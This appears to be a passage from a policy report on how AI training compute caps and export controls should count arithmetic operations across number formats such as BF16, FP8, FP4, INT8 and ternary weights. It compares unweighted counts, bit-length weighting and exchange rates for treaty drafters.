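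Some American rules count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved that September, uses the same phrase. The law regulates developers of "frontier models", and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. So did the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation that would have restricted exports of some large models' parameters, but the Commerce Department rescinded it.

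The phrase in the order and the California law does not weight operations by number format, so on a plain reading each operation counts once. It also covers integer formats, which the European term "floating-point operations" may not cover.

The executive order also required owners to report any computing cluster with a "theoretical maximum" of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. About 101,000 H100s reach that rate in 16-bit formats, but about 50,000 are enough in 8-bit formats. If the maximum is measured in the chip's fastest format, the threshold covers smaller and smaller clusters as chips gain faster short formats. A cap on total operations doesn't have this problem, because it counts only the operations the chips perform.

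Under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, the number format would have mattered indirectly, through its effect on cost. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version that, from 2027, would have covered a newly trained model only if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Training in 8 bits takes about half the chip time of training in 16 bits, so 10^26 operations cost about half as much. A test in dollars therefore favors short formats about as much as weighting operations by bit length does. The governor vetoed a later version of the bill.

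The federal government now relies on tests instead. Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, it uses a classified benchmarking process to identify models by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### How far the count is off

The unweighted count is exact if an operation trains a model equally well in every format. This is nearly true for FP32 and BF16. Erben and colleagues cite no experiment for their claim about FP32, but the formula from Kumar and colleagues supports it. With γ at 4, as before, an FP32 operation is worth about 1.06 BF16 operations, which may be too high because the formula tends to exaggerate the harm from rounding. An FP8 operation is also close, at 0.96 to 1.00 BF16 operations.

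The claim fails for 4-bit formats. Erben and colleagues give no examples below FP8, which they describe as "showing promise" while 16 bits was still the industry standard. NVIDIA published its long 4-bit training run in the same year.

The next table estimates how much BF16 training a developer could match under an unweighted cap of 10^24. It uses the shares of low-precision arithmetic from NVIDIA's two runs (at most 95% in FP8 and 84% in 4 bits) and the worth of each format from the previous section. For example, the low figure for NVFP4 is 0.16 + (0.84 × 0.56) = 0.63.

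| Main format of the run | Unweighted count | Equivalent in BF16 operations | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 10^24 | 10^24 | none |
| FP8 | 10^24 | 0.96 to 1.00 × 10^24 | up to 4% |
| NVFP4 | 10^24 | 0.63 to 0.70 × 10^24 | 43% to 59% |
| MXFP4, without Quartet | 10^24 | 0.46 × 10^24 | about 116% |

For 4-bit runs, the overstatement is larger than the 30% error the Commission tolerates in a company's estimate. Still, a factor of 1.5 equals only about four and a half months of algorithmic progress at the rate MIRI cites.

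The error also has a consistent direction. As long as no format has a worth above 1,

Σ (worth_f × N_f) ≤ Σ N_f

so the unweighted count is never smaller than the BF16 equivalent. A developer who stays under 10^24 operations cannot get more out of them than 10^24 BF16 operations would give, whatever mixture of formats the run uses. (FP32 breaks the inequality slightly, by about 6% at most, and it is much slower.) The parties don't have to know the worth of FP4 to rely on this. If better software raises it, the overstatement shrinks and the limit still holds. Treaty drafters who chose a low cap out of caution, as MIRI did, should find this attractive.

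The rule's strictness has a drawback, however, which is more serious in a treaty than in the laws that use the rule today. In Europe, a company above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Officials can therefore correct a bad count in either direction, and in the meantime the company has extra duties but can go on training. A cap of the kind that MIRI proposes would forbid the run. Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An error of 50% hardly matters for that purpose, but under a cap it could wrongly block a run counted as 20% over the limit.

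Counting every operation as one is not reliably strict when a rule compares two runs. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations, mostly in NVFP4, and the modification takes 0.9 × 10^24 in BF16. The unweighted ratio is 30%, below the threshold. In BF16 equivalents, the original took about 2 × 10^24, so the ratio is about 45%, above the threshold. A treaty that limited post-training to a fraction of the main run would have the same weakness. MIRI's draft avoids it by giving post-training its own absolute limit.

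### What developers would do under such a cap

A developer close to an unweighted cap wants the most training from each counted operation, so 4-bit formats are much less attractive. They still save chip time, but a developer who uses them gives up about a third of the training the cap allows.

The choice between BF16 and FP8 depends on the size of the cap. At peak speed, 10^24 operations take about 280,000 H100-hours in BF16 and 140,000 in FP8. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, that costs $560,000 in BF16 and $280,000 in FP8. A developer might well pay the difference to gain up to 4% more effective training. At Aguirre's cap of 10^27, BF16 would cost an extra $280 million, and most developers would probably stay with FP8. So the rule would mainly discourage 4-bit training, and developers would use more chips and electricity to reach the cap.

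A related objection is that counting every operation as one is inconsistent with how recomputation is treated. When developers recalculate intermediate results to save memory, the Frontier Model Forum excludes the extra operations because they do not make the model more capable, and the Commission also excludes them. But if operations that add nothing to a model are not counted, an operation that adds 0.6 as much as another should presumably count as 0.6. The Forum's reasoning therefore points towards exchange rates between formats when their operations contribute different amounts to the model.

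The best answer to this is that leaving out a whole class of operations is more practical than counting each operation as a fraction. Leaving out a class takes one decision, which holds whatever the software. A fraction has to come from experiments, and the previous section showed how much these fractions vary with the training method. The unweighted count is therefore defensible as a convenient upper limit, even though the Forum's claim that only the number of operations matters is false for 4-bit formats.

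### Whether integer operations count

The guarantee holds only if the count includes every operation. An operation that the legal definition misses has a weight of zero, which makes the cap too lax.

INT8, an integer format, is the most immediate case. The AI Act's threshold applies to floating-point operations, which Article 3(67) defines, in essence, as mathematical operations or assignments involving floating-point numbers. Suppose a company used the *Jetfire* method to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, 95% of them in INT8. On a literal reading, only the other 5%, or 10^24 operations, would count, and the model would fall far below the threshold of 10^25. Paragraph 125 doesn't settle the matter, because its phrase "independently of floating-point precision" refers to floating-point formats.

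The first of three replies comes from the definition itself, which describes floating-point numbers as integers of fixed precision scaled by an exponent of a fixed base. An INT8 number in a block whose shared scale factor is a power of two arguably fits that description. The fit is worse if the scale factor can take any value, and it would be absurd for a company's legal duties to depend on how it rounds its scale factors.

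A better reply is that the Commission's formula for estimating a large language model's compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, does not include number format, so an INT8 run gets the same total as an otherwise identical BF16 run. Under the guidelines, companies should also include, as a general rule, "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission would therefore probably count INT8 in full, although a court could still prefer the literal reading.

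A new treaty can avoid the argument by using wording that explicitly covers INT8, such as the American phrase "integer or floating-point operations" or the Frontier Model Forum's "any numerical operation".

### Networks that add instead of multiplying

Operations in ternary networks are harder to count, because these networks remove some of them. Each parameter is −1, 0 or +1. Multiplying an activation by +1 leaves it unchanged, by −1 flips its sign, and by 0 removes it. The chip therefore needs no multiplier for these products, only addition and subtraction. BitNet, a family of language models that began with two-valued parameters and later moved to ternary ones, works this way.

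Erben and colleagues advise regulators to count the "actual operations performed rather than theoretical full-precision equivalents". For a ternary network, the count depends on the chip. Ordinary chips still multiply in 16 bits, even when one of the numbers is 1, so all six of the usual operations count.

A chip built for ternary arithmetic could use fewer operations for training. The parameters enter two of the three matrix products in training, the forward product and the one that carries the error back. In both, the chip could drop the multiplication, leaving one operation instead of two. The third product combines gradients with activations, neither of which is ternary, so it would still take two operations. The total would fall from six to four. If a third of the parameters are zero and the chip skips them, the first two products would take two thirds of an operation each, and the total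 would be 3.3.

| Training run | Operations in the usual formula | Operations the chip performs |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 6 | 6 |
| INT8 in all three products | 6 | 6 (integer) |
| Ternary parameters, ordinary chips | 6 | 6 |
| Ternary parameters, chip that only adds | 6 | 4 |
| The same, skipping a third of the parameters | 6 | 3.3 |

Erben and colleagues suggest that the six operations per parameter and token could fall as low as 0.16 for large BitNet models, but they derive that number from energy use, not from a count of operations. By their own advice, the reduction in training is far smaller. Still, a drop from six operations to four would let a developer under a cap train a model with 50% more parameters on the same data.

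In two-valued networks, where every parameter and activation is −1 or +1, it is unclear what counts as an operation. A chip can pack 64 parameters into one 64-bit word and 64 activations into another, then multiply all 64 pairs with a single logical instruction. A second instruction counts the matching bits, which gives the sum. An inspector could count this as 2 operations or 128, and a logical instruction may not qualify as an "integer or floating-point operation" at all.

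### Replacing arithmetic with table lookups

A chip can also look results up instead of calculating them. In the GPT-3 layer from the first section, each token has a row of 12,288 activations and the result has 49,152 entries. The row splits into 3,072 groups of four neighbouring activations. If every parameter is −1 or +1, the activations in a group can combine in only 16 ways, so the chip can calculate the group's 16 sums once and store them. For each entry of the result, the chip then looks up one stored sum per group and adds these sums together.

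The usual method takes 24,576 operations per entry. The lookup method produces the same result with 3,072 lookups and about 3,072 additions per entry, plus about three more additions per entry to fill the tables. The total falls to a quarter if lookups count as operations and to an eighth if they don't. This example is an illustration and doesn't describe any known training run. The third product in training would still take two operations per parameter, since its inputs take too many values for small tables.

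The AI Act's definition covers "assignments", which could include reading a number from a table and storing it. But chips constantly move numbers in and out of memory during any training run, and nobody includes those moves in a FLOP count. A regulator who counted them for lookup tables would have to explain why they don't count elsewhere.

### Counting the mathematics or the machine

These cases all arise because an operation count can mean either the operations a chip performs or the operations the mathematics requires. The two counts agree for ordinary training in any format from FP32 to FP4, so nobody has had much reason to choose between them.

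Erben and colleagues count every operation as one so that their basic principle, counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, applies the same way to every model. This is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know how much computing took place, but under a cap it gives developers an incentive to find methods that do the same training with fewer countable operations.

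In outline, the second option would have developers count 2 × m × k × n operations whenever a run multiplies an m × k table by a k × n table, however the chip obtains the result. INT8 products, ternary additions, logical instructions and lookups would then count the same as BF16 arithmetic. The rule also covers mathematical shortcuts such as Strassen's method, which multiplies two 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. The rule probably overstates the training that a ternary network gets, since rounding to three values loses information, but that error makes the cap stricter, as does the one for FP4.

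A rule that counts every operation as one would need an exception for parameters that contribute nothing to the computation. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. They do the same for NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity pattern, which sets half the parameters to zero in small groups so that the chip can skip them. A ternary network also contains many zeros, and its developer would ask for the same exception. The rule could exclude parameters that a fixed pattern sets to zero but count those that merely round to zero, because a rounded parameter can become −1 or +1 again at the next training step.

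## Weighting operations by bit length

Bit-length weighting counts an operation in proportion to the length of the numbers it multiplies, so a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. None of the laws in the previous section counts training this way. The idea comes from US export controls, which use it to rate chips. It works fairly well for that purpose, but applying it to a training run greatly reduces the count for operations in short formats.

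### How the United States rates a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export license. Entry 3A090 of the US control list covers AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines their Total Processing Performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet.

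The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) shows that Hopper, the H100's chip generation, does exactly twice as many multiply-accumulates per clock tick in FP8 as in FP16. The H100's 8-bit speed is therefore about 1,980 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP of 1,980 × 8 = 15,840.

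The technical notes to the entry settle three details that a treaty would also have to settle.

- If the two inputs have different lengths, the longer one sets the bit length. A 4-bit parameter times an 8-bit activation is an 8-bit operation, and a ternary parameter times a BF16 activation is a 16-bit one.
- If a chip has a faster mode for sparse tables, in which it skips some of the zeros, only the speed for dense tables counts.
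- If a chip supports several formats and they give different values, the highest value counts.

The rule on mixed inputs is also useful for a cap, because it does not lower the operation count for quantization-aware training in which the chip still multiplies in 16 bits.

The rule on sparse tables can change a chip's rating by a factor of two. Tirumala and Wong advertise 20 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for a Blackwell chip (1 petaFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion operations per second). This appears to be the speed for sparse tables, because a later NVIDIA comparison implies 10 petaFLOP/s for dense ones. The chip's TPP is therefore about 40,000 instead of 80,000.

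### The thresholds

The 2023 rule requires a license to export a chip to China and many other countries if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that a chip can reach this threshold with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Smaller chips also need a license if their performance is high for their size. For example, a chip needs one if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of advanced circuitry. Covering these chips makes it harder to avoid the control by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

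Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licenses to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports from the United States of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Exporters must meet several conditions, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications, including TPP, before they ship.

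In November 2026 the bureau extended TPP from single chips to data centers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP. The rule covers data centers anywhere and counts linked ones together. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which is consistent with dividing 12,000,000 by 15,840 TPP per chip. At least one draft treaty also uses TPP to measure clusters.

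The next table converts each threshold into trillions of operations per second.

| Threshold | TPP | In 16-bit formats | In 8-bit formats | In 4-bit formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License requirement, per chip (2023) | 4,800 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Case-by-case review for China, per chip (January 2026) | 21,000 | 1,312 | 2,625 | 5,250 |
| Remote access, per data center (November 2026) | 12,000,000 | 750,000 | 1,500,000 | 3,000,000 |

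### Chips that break the proportion

A chip has the same TPP in every format only if halving the bit length doubles its speed. This holds for the H100, but not for all of NVIDIA's newer chips. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* puts the dense speed of Blackwell Ultra at up to 15 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4, three times its speed in FP8.

| Chip | Format | Peak dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
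|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16 | 990 | 15,840 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1,980 | 15,840 |
| Blackwell | FP8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell | FP6 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Blackwell | FP4 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | FP8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | FP4 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

Because TPP is the highest value across number formats, Blackwell Ultra's TPP is 60,000, 50% higher than Blackwell's. But both chips have the same peak speed for training in FP8.

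This could matter for a chip near a threshold. Suppose a chip does 2,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,000, below the 21,000 threshold. If the chip is three times as fast in 4 bits, its TPP rises to 30,000 and the presumption of refusal applies again. The manufacturer could bring the TPP back below the threshold by slowing down 4-bit arithmetic, which would not affect customers who train in 8 bits.

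FP6, a 6-bit format, has the opposite problem. Blackwell processes it no faster than FP8, so the chip's TPP in FP6 is only 30,000. This doesn't lower the chip's rating, but in a training run an FP6 operation would count as 3/8 and an FP8 operation as 1/2, although both take the same chip time.

The gap will probably matter more with NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. NVIDIA lists its NVFP4 speed as 35 petaFLOP/s for training and 50 petaFLOP/s for inference (running a finished model), which correspond to TPPs of 140,000 and 200,000. Which TPP counts depends on whether the faster speed applies to dense matrices.

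Peak speeds are also an imperfect guide to how fast chips train. NVIDIA reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra chips using NVFP4 finished a standard training benchmark in 64.6 minutes, 1.9 times as fast as 512 Blackwell chips using FP8. The peak speeds differ by a factor of 3 and the TPP ratings by a factor of 1.5, so neither ratio predicts the speedup well.

### Two earlier formulas

Earlier export controls also gave partial credit for operations on short numbers. For more than a decade, officials rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. CTP's word-length factor is usually given as 1/3 + bits/96, though anyone reusing it should check it against the old regulations. Under this formula, a 64-bit operation counts as 1, a 16-bit operation as 0.5 and an 8-bit operation as 0.42. An 8-bit operation would be worth 0.83 of a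 16-bit one, a much smaller discount than under TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the United States stopped using CTP. Officials wanted to control machines for demanding scientific work, such as military simulations, which need 64-bit numbers. By then, cheap processors had special circuits for operations on the shorter numbers used in sound and video. Counting those operations overstated the scientific capability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. CTP was also hard to calculate, and it scored clusters of ordinary processors as high as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for national security.

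The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. To put different types of processor on a common scale, it multiplies the peak rate of these operations by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Officials based the 0.3 on a rough comparison of how the two kinds of machine performed on real applications. The control level was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a machine without vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

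APP is still in use, and Intel still publishes values for its processors. But it doesn't work for AI, since almost all training arithmetic uses numbers of 32 bits or fewer. A chip with no 64-bit circuits would score zero however fast it trained. Short operations have thus gone from partial credit in CTP to none in APP and back to partial credit in TPP, because officials were trying to control different uses. A treaty on training has its own purpose, so its drafters can't simply reuse a weight from any of these metrics.

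The change from CTP to APP gives an idea of how long it takes states to revise a shared formula. The US government assessed its needs in 2004 and proposed a new control level in April 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed to the change that December, and the American rule followed in April 2006. To convert some older thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security found a processor that had just reached the old limit and calculated its score under the new formula. One limit was roughly the performance of Intel's 386, so the 386's APP became the new limit. If parties to a compute cap changed their counting rule, they could convert the cap in the same way, using a known training run.

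### From a chip's speed to a run's total

TPP is a rate, so getting a total requires multiplying it by time. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s train in FP8 for 30 days at 40% of their peak. Multiplying their combined TPP by the running time and by 40% gives 1.6 × 10^25, which is the number of operations times their bit length. Dividing by 16 gives about 1.0 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit terms. The unweighted count for the same run is about 2.1 × 10^24.

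The weight affects a training run's total differently from a chip's rating. A chip does more operations per second in a shorter format, and the weight cancels out the extra speed, so regulators can rate the chip without knowing which format the buyer will use. In a training run, the weight leaves the extra operations uncounted, even though they took place and most of them improved the model.

Suppose two developers each train for a week on the same number of H100s, one in BF16 and the other in FP8, each at the same share of its format's peak speed. The FP8 developer performs twice as many operations, and each is worth at least 0.96 of a BF16 operation. But bit-length weighting gives the two runs the same count.

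On chips like the H100, a weighted cap in effect limits chip time. A cap of 10^24 allows about 280,000 H100-hours at peak speed, whether the developer trains in BF16 or FP8. This is the best argument for the rule, because outsiders can observe chips and hours more easily than arithmetic. But chip time measures how much hardware a developer used, while a cap is supposed to limit the resulting model.

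The rule doesn't limit chip time consistently on newer hardware. On Blackwell Ultra, a weighted total of 10^24 takes about 111,000 chip-hours in FP8 and 74,000 in FP4. For these times to be equal, an FP4 operation would have to count as a third of an FP8 operation instead of half.

The next table shows how much training a weighted cap of 10^24 allows, under the same assumptions as the table for the unweighted count. For example, with 84% of the arithmetic in 4 bits, an average operation in the NVFP4 run counts as 0.16 + (0.84 × 0.25) = 0.37, so the developer may perform 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

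| Main format of the run | Operations allowed | Equivalent in BF16 operations |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.5 × 10^24 | 0.53 × 10^24 |
| BF16 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| FP8 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| NVFP4 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| MXFP4, without Quartet | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The FP8 run gets almost twice as much training as the BF16 run, whereas the unweighted count treats them nearly equally.

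FP8 and NVFP4 come out about equal because the 4-bit run still did a sixth of its work in BF16, which counts at full weight. If better software let developers move everything to NVFP4 without making each operation worth less, the cap would allow the equivalent of 2.2 to 2.6 × 10^24 BF16 operations. NVIDIA's runs diverged when every linear layer used FP4, so this figure is an upper limit. Developers would still have a strong reason to work on the problem, because halving the bit length halves the count per operation, and they gain whenever the shorter operation is worth more than half as much as the longer one. A future 2-bit format would therefore be attractive even if its operations were worth only a little more than half as much as 4-bit ones.

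In NVIDIA's benchmark, both sets of chips had to train the model to the same quality. If both runs needed about the same number of operations, the NVFP4 run would count for roughly half as much as the FP8 run.

Bit-length weighting therefore understates what nearly every low-precision run achieves and makes the cap too lax, the opposite of the unweighted count's error. Some older INT4 methods are an exception, because their operations are worth less than a quarter of a BF16 operation. A drafter who set a low cap out of caution should worry more about understating runs than overstating them.

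Negotiators could offset the discount by lowering the cap. If they expected everyone to train in FP8 and wanted to allow 10^24 operations, they could set the weighted cap at 5.25 × 10^23. But a developer who trains in BF16 could then perform only about half as many operations, because the two formats would still be weighted differently.

### Multiplying the two bit lengths

Counting in proportion to bits looks natural, but it doesn't match how multiplication works. A chip can build one 16-bit product out of 8-bit ones. Split each 16-bit number into a high part and a low part of 8 bits each:

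x = 256a + b and y = 256c + d

Then

x × y = 65,536 × ac + 256 × (ad + bc) + bd

A chip can multiply two 16-bit integers, 256a + b and 256c + d, by doing four 8-bit multiplications (ac, ad, bc and bd), then shifting the results and adding them. For example, 1,234 is 4 × 256 + 210 and 5,678 is 22 × 256 + 46. The four products are 88, 184, 4,620 and 9,660, which combine to give 7,006,652, the product of 1,234 and 5,678.

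A weight that measured the amount of multiplication would give both methods the same count. The table leaves out the shifts and additions.

| Weight of a product | One 16-bit product | Four 8-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bit length | 16 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| First bit length × second bit length | 16 × 16 = 256 | 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 |

Only the product of the two bit lengths passes this test. Researchers who compress neural networks use a measure of this kind, often called bit operations (BOPs). They multiply the number of multiply-accumulates by both the bit length of the parameters and that of the activations. The GPT-3 layer from the first section needs about 604 million multiply-accumulates per token. That is 155 billion bit operations with 16-bit parameters and activations, and 19 billion, or an eighth as many, with 4-bit parameters and 8-bit activations. TPP would treat the second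 case as 8-bit arithmetic and count it as half of the first.

The product of bit lengths is also closer to the work a multiplier does, which Patel notes grows roughly with the square of the length. The match is not exact, because a well-known shortcut, Karatsuba's method, builds the product of two 16-bit numbers from three smaller products. If a and b are the 8-bit halves of one number and c and d those of the other, the method gets the middle term by multiplying a + b by c + d and subtracting ac and bd. The two sums can need 9 bits, so the total is 64 + 64 + 81 = 209 instead of 256.

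As a rule for a cap, though, weighting by the product of bit lengths would be worse than linear weighting. It would count an FP8 operation as 1/4 of a BF16 operation and an FP4 operation as 1/16. Based on the same two NVIDIA runs as before, a cap of 10^24 would allow the equivalent of 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 BF16 operations in FP8 and 3.0 to 3.3 × 10^24 in NVFP4.

All three weights are powers of the relative bit length:

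w = (bits ÷ 16)^k

With k = 0 every operation counts as one, with k = 1 the weight is linear in bit length, and with k = 2 it is the product of the two lengths (if they are equal). The measured worth of an FP8 operation matches a k between 0 and 0.06, and that of an NVFP4 operation matches a k between 0.3 and 0.4. So no single power fits both formats, though for both the unweighted count is closer to the measured worth than the linear one. This is because training doesn't need exact products. Reproducing a 16-bit product exactly takes four 8-bit operations, but a single 8-bit operation improves the model nearly as much as a 16-bit one.

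Weighting has an advantage that this comparison omits: it removes an incentive to pack several short products into one long operation. To multiply both 5 and 3 by 7, a chip can store the pair as 5 × 256 + 3 = 1,283 and multiply once. The result, 8,981, is 35 × 256 + 21, which contains both answers. The unweighted count falls from two operations to one. With linear weights, the two 4-bit operations count as 8 and the single 16-bit operation counts as 16, so the developer gains nothing by packing. Packing is awkward in practice, because long sums need spare bits to keep the answers from overlapping. A treaty that counted the multiplications in the training calculation, rather than those the chip executes, would close this gap without weights.

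### Whether shared scale factors count

The bit length of a block-scaled format depends on whether the regulator counts the extra bits that store the shared scale factors.

| Format | Bits per value | Weight without scale bits | Weight with scale bits | All-4-bit operations allowed under a cap of 10^24, with scale bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.250 | 0.266 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

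Without the scale bits, both formats would allow 4 × 10^24 operations. TPP probably leaves them out, because it uses the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication. A chip can multiply the 4-bit numbers in a group, add up the products and apply the scale factors once to the sum, so the scale factors aren't inputs to each product. But the definition doesn't mention scale factors, so a manufacturer and a regulator could interpret it differently.

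Counting the scale bits would give an NVFP4 operation 6% more weight than an MXFP4 one, but the experiments suggest that it is worth over 50% more (0.56 against 0.36, without Quartet). The correction goes in the right direction but is far too small to make the weights accurate.

A better reason to count the scale bits is that leaving them out gives developers a reason to shrink the groups. If only two numbers shared an 8-bit scale factor, each would take up 8 bits but still count as a 4-bit number. Smaller groups reduce the rounding error, so the developer would get better training for the same count. Current hardware limits this because, as Tirumala and Wong describe, each scale factor on Blackwell applies to a group of fixed length, and software can't change which numbers share one. But a company that designs its own chips could choose a smaller group. If drafters want to leave scale bits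 out for simplicity, they should set a minimum group size, such as 16, and count the scale bits in any format with smaller groups.

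## Exchange rates between formats

A treaty could instead list the formats in an annex and state how much an operation in each is worth in a reference format. The weights in the counting formula would then come from that list and need not follow bit length. For example, the annex might give BF16 a rate of 1 and NVFP4 a rate of 0.6. A run of 10^24 operations with the same mix as NVIDIA's long 4-bit run, 84% in NVFP4 and the rest in BF16, would then count as (0.84 × 0.6 + 0.16) × 10^24, or 6.6 × 10^23.

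Each entry would need to specify the format's layout, the group size, the format of the scale factors and probably the format of the running total. The label "4-bit floating point" is too broad because it covers both NVFP4 and MXFP4. Both use the E2M1 layout, yet estimates from comparable experiments are 0.56 for an NVFP4 operation and 0.36 for an MXFP4 operation.

### Where a rate could come from

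Relative speed is the easiest basis to check, because data sheets list chips' speeds. The rate is a reference chip's speed in the reference format divided by its speed in the other format. An H100 is twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so an FP8 operation gets a rate of 0.5. However, the rate depends on the chip. If Blackwell, like the H100, is half as fast in 16 bits as in 8, its rate for FP4 is 2,500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.25, and Blackwell Ultra's is 2,500 ÷ 15,000 = 0.17. On a chip without 4-bit circuits, software has to emulate FP4 in a longer format. If that format is BF16, the rate is 1 or slightly more.

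Negotiators could also compare the energy or the silicon area that an operation needs. For a language model with 30 billion parameters on chips made with a 7-nanometre process, Erben and colleagues give 5.21 units of energy for FP16 multiplications and 2.45 for the additions. (They label the unit picojoules, probably a slip for joules, but only the ratios matter.) If the energy for multiplying is proportional to the square of the bit length and the energy for adding is proportional to the bit length, FP4 needs 0.33 units for multiplying and 0.61 for adding, so its rate is 0.94 ÷ 7.66 = 0.12. But real chips keep the running total in a longer format. If the additions use as much energy as in FP16, the rate triples to 0.36. Area should give similar results, since a bigger circuit generally uses more power. Neither calculation includes the energy for moving numbers in and out of memory, which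 can exceed the energy for the arithmetic.

The third basis is the equal-loss rate, which is an operation's worth as measured in training experiments. In *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 64 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.267 in BF16 and 2.286 in FP4, a gap of 0.838%. By the earlier figure of 36% more tokens per percentage point, the FP4 run would need 1.36^0.838 = 1.29 times as many tokens to match the BF16 loss, so its average operation is worth 0.77 of a BF16 operation.

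The table shows how much the three bases differ. The last column applies each FP4 rate to a run that does 84% of its arithmetic in 4 bits, under a cap of 10^24 operations.

| Basis | Rate for FP8 | Rate for FP4 | Operations allowed in the 4-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on Blackwell | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Speed on Blackwell Ultra | 0.5 | 0.17 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Energy, short running total | 0.33 | 0.12 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
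| Energy, 16-bit running total | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Equal loss, 8-billion-parameter NVFP4 runs | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 1.4 to 1.6 × 10^24 |

For FP4, the highest rate in the table is about five times the lowest because each basis measures something different. A speed-based cap limits chip time, an energy-based cap limits electricity, and an equal-loss cap limits how well the model is trained. A training cap is meant to limit the model, so equal loss is the right basis in principle.

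Another advantage is that researchers can measure it without the chip in question. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), every 4-bit multiplication actually ran in BF16 on Huawei's Ascend 910B3 chips, while software rounded the inputs exactly as 4-bit hardware would. The loss curves are therefore those that a real 4-bit chip would produce, though the experiment could not measure speed or energy use. The parties would have to decide which rate in the annex applies to such runs, since the chip performs BF16 operations but the model turns out like one trained in FP4.

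The parties also have to specify the text on which "equal loss" is measured. The two models in *Full-Stack FP4* differed in training loss, but on two other collections of text the FP4 model had a slightly better average perplexity (26.665 against 26.675). A negotiator who preferred that test could argue for an exchange rate of 1. The difference is surely noise, but it would be easier to dismiss if the parties had agreed on the test beforehand.

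### What an energy-based rate does to a cap

The energy-based exchange rate is most extreme for BitNet. For the same 30-billion-parameter model, Erben and colleagues put BitNet's energy use at 0.06 units for multiplication and 0.14 for addition. The total is 0.20, compared with 7.66 in FP16, a ratio of 38.3. They divide the usual six operations per parameter per token by this ratio and get 0.16.

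Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the standard formula. A BitNet model with the same number of parameters and training tokens would count as about 10^24, so a run that is 38 times MIRI's cap by the standard formula would just about comply. The count also varies within BitNet, because the energy savings that Erben and colleagues cite range from 8.8-fold to 38.8-fold. With 8.8-fold savings, the coefficient would be 0.68, about four times as high as with 38.8-fold savings.

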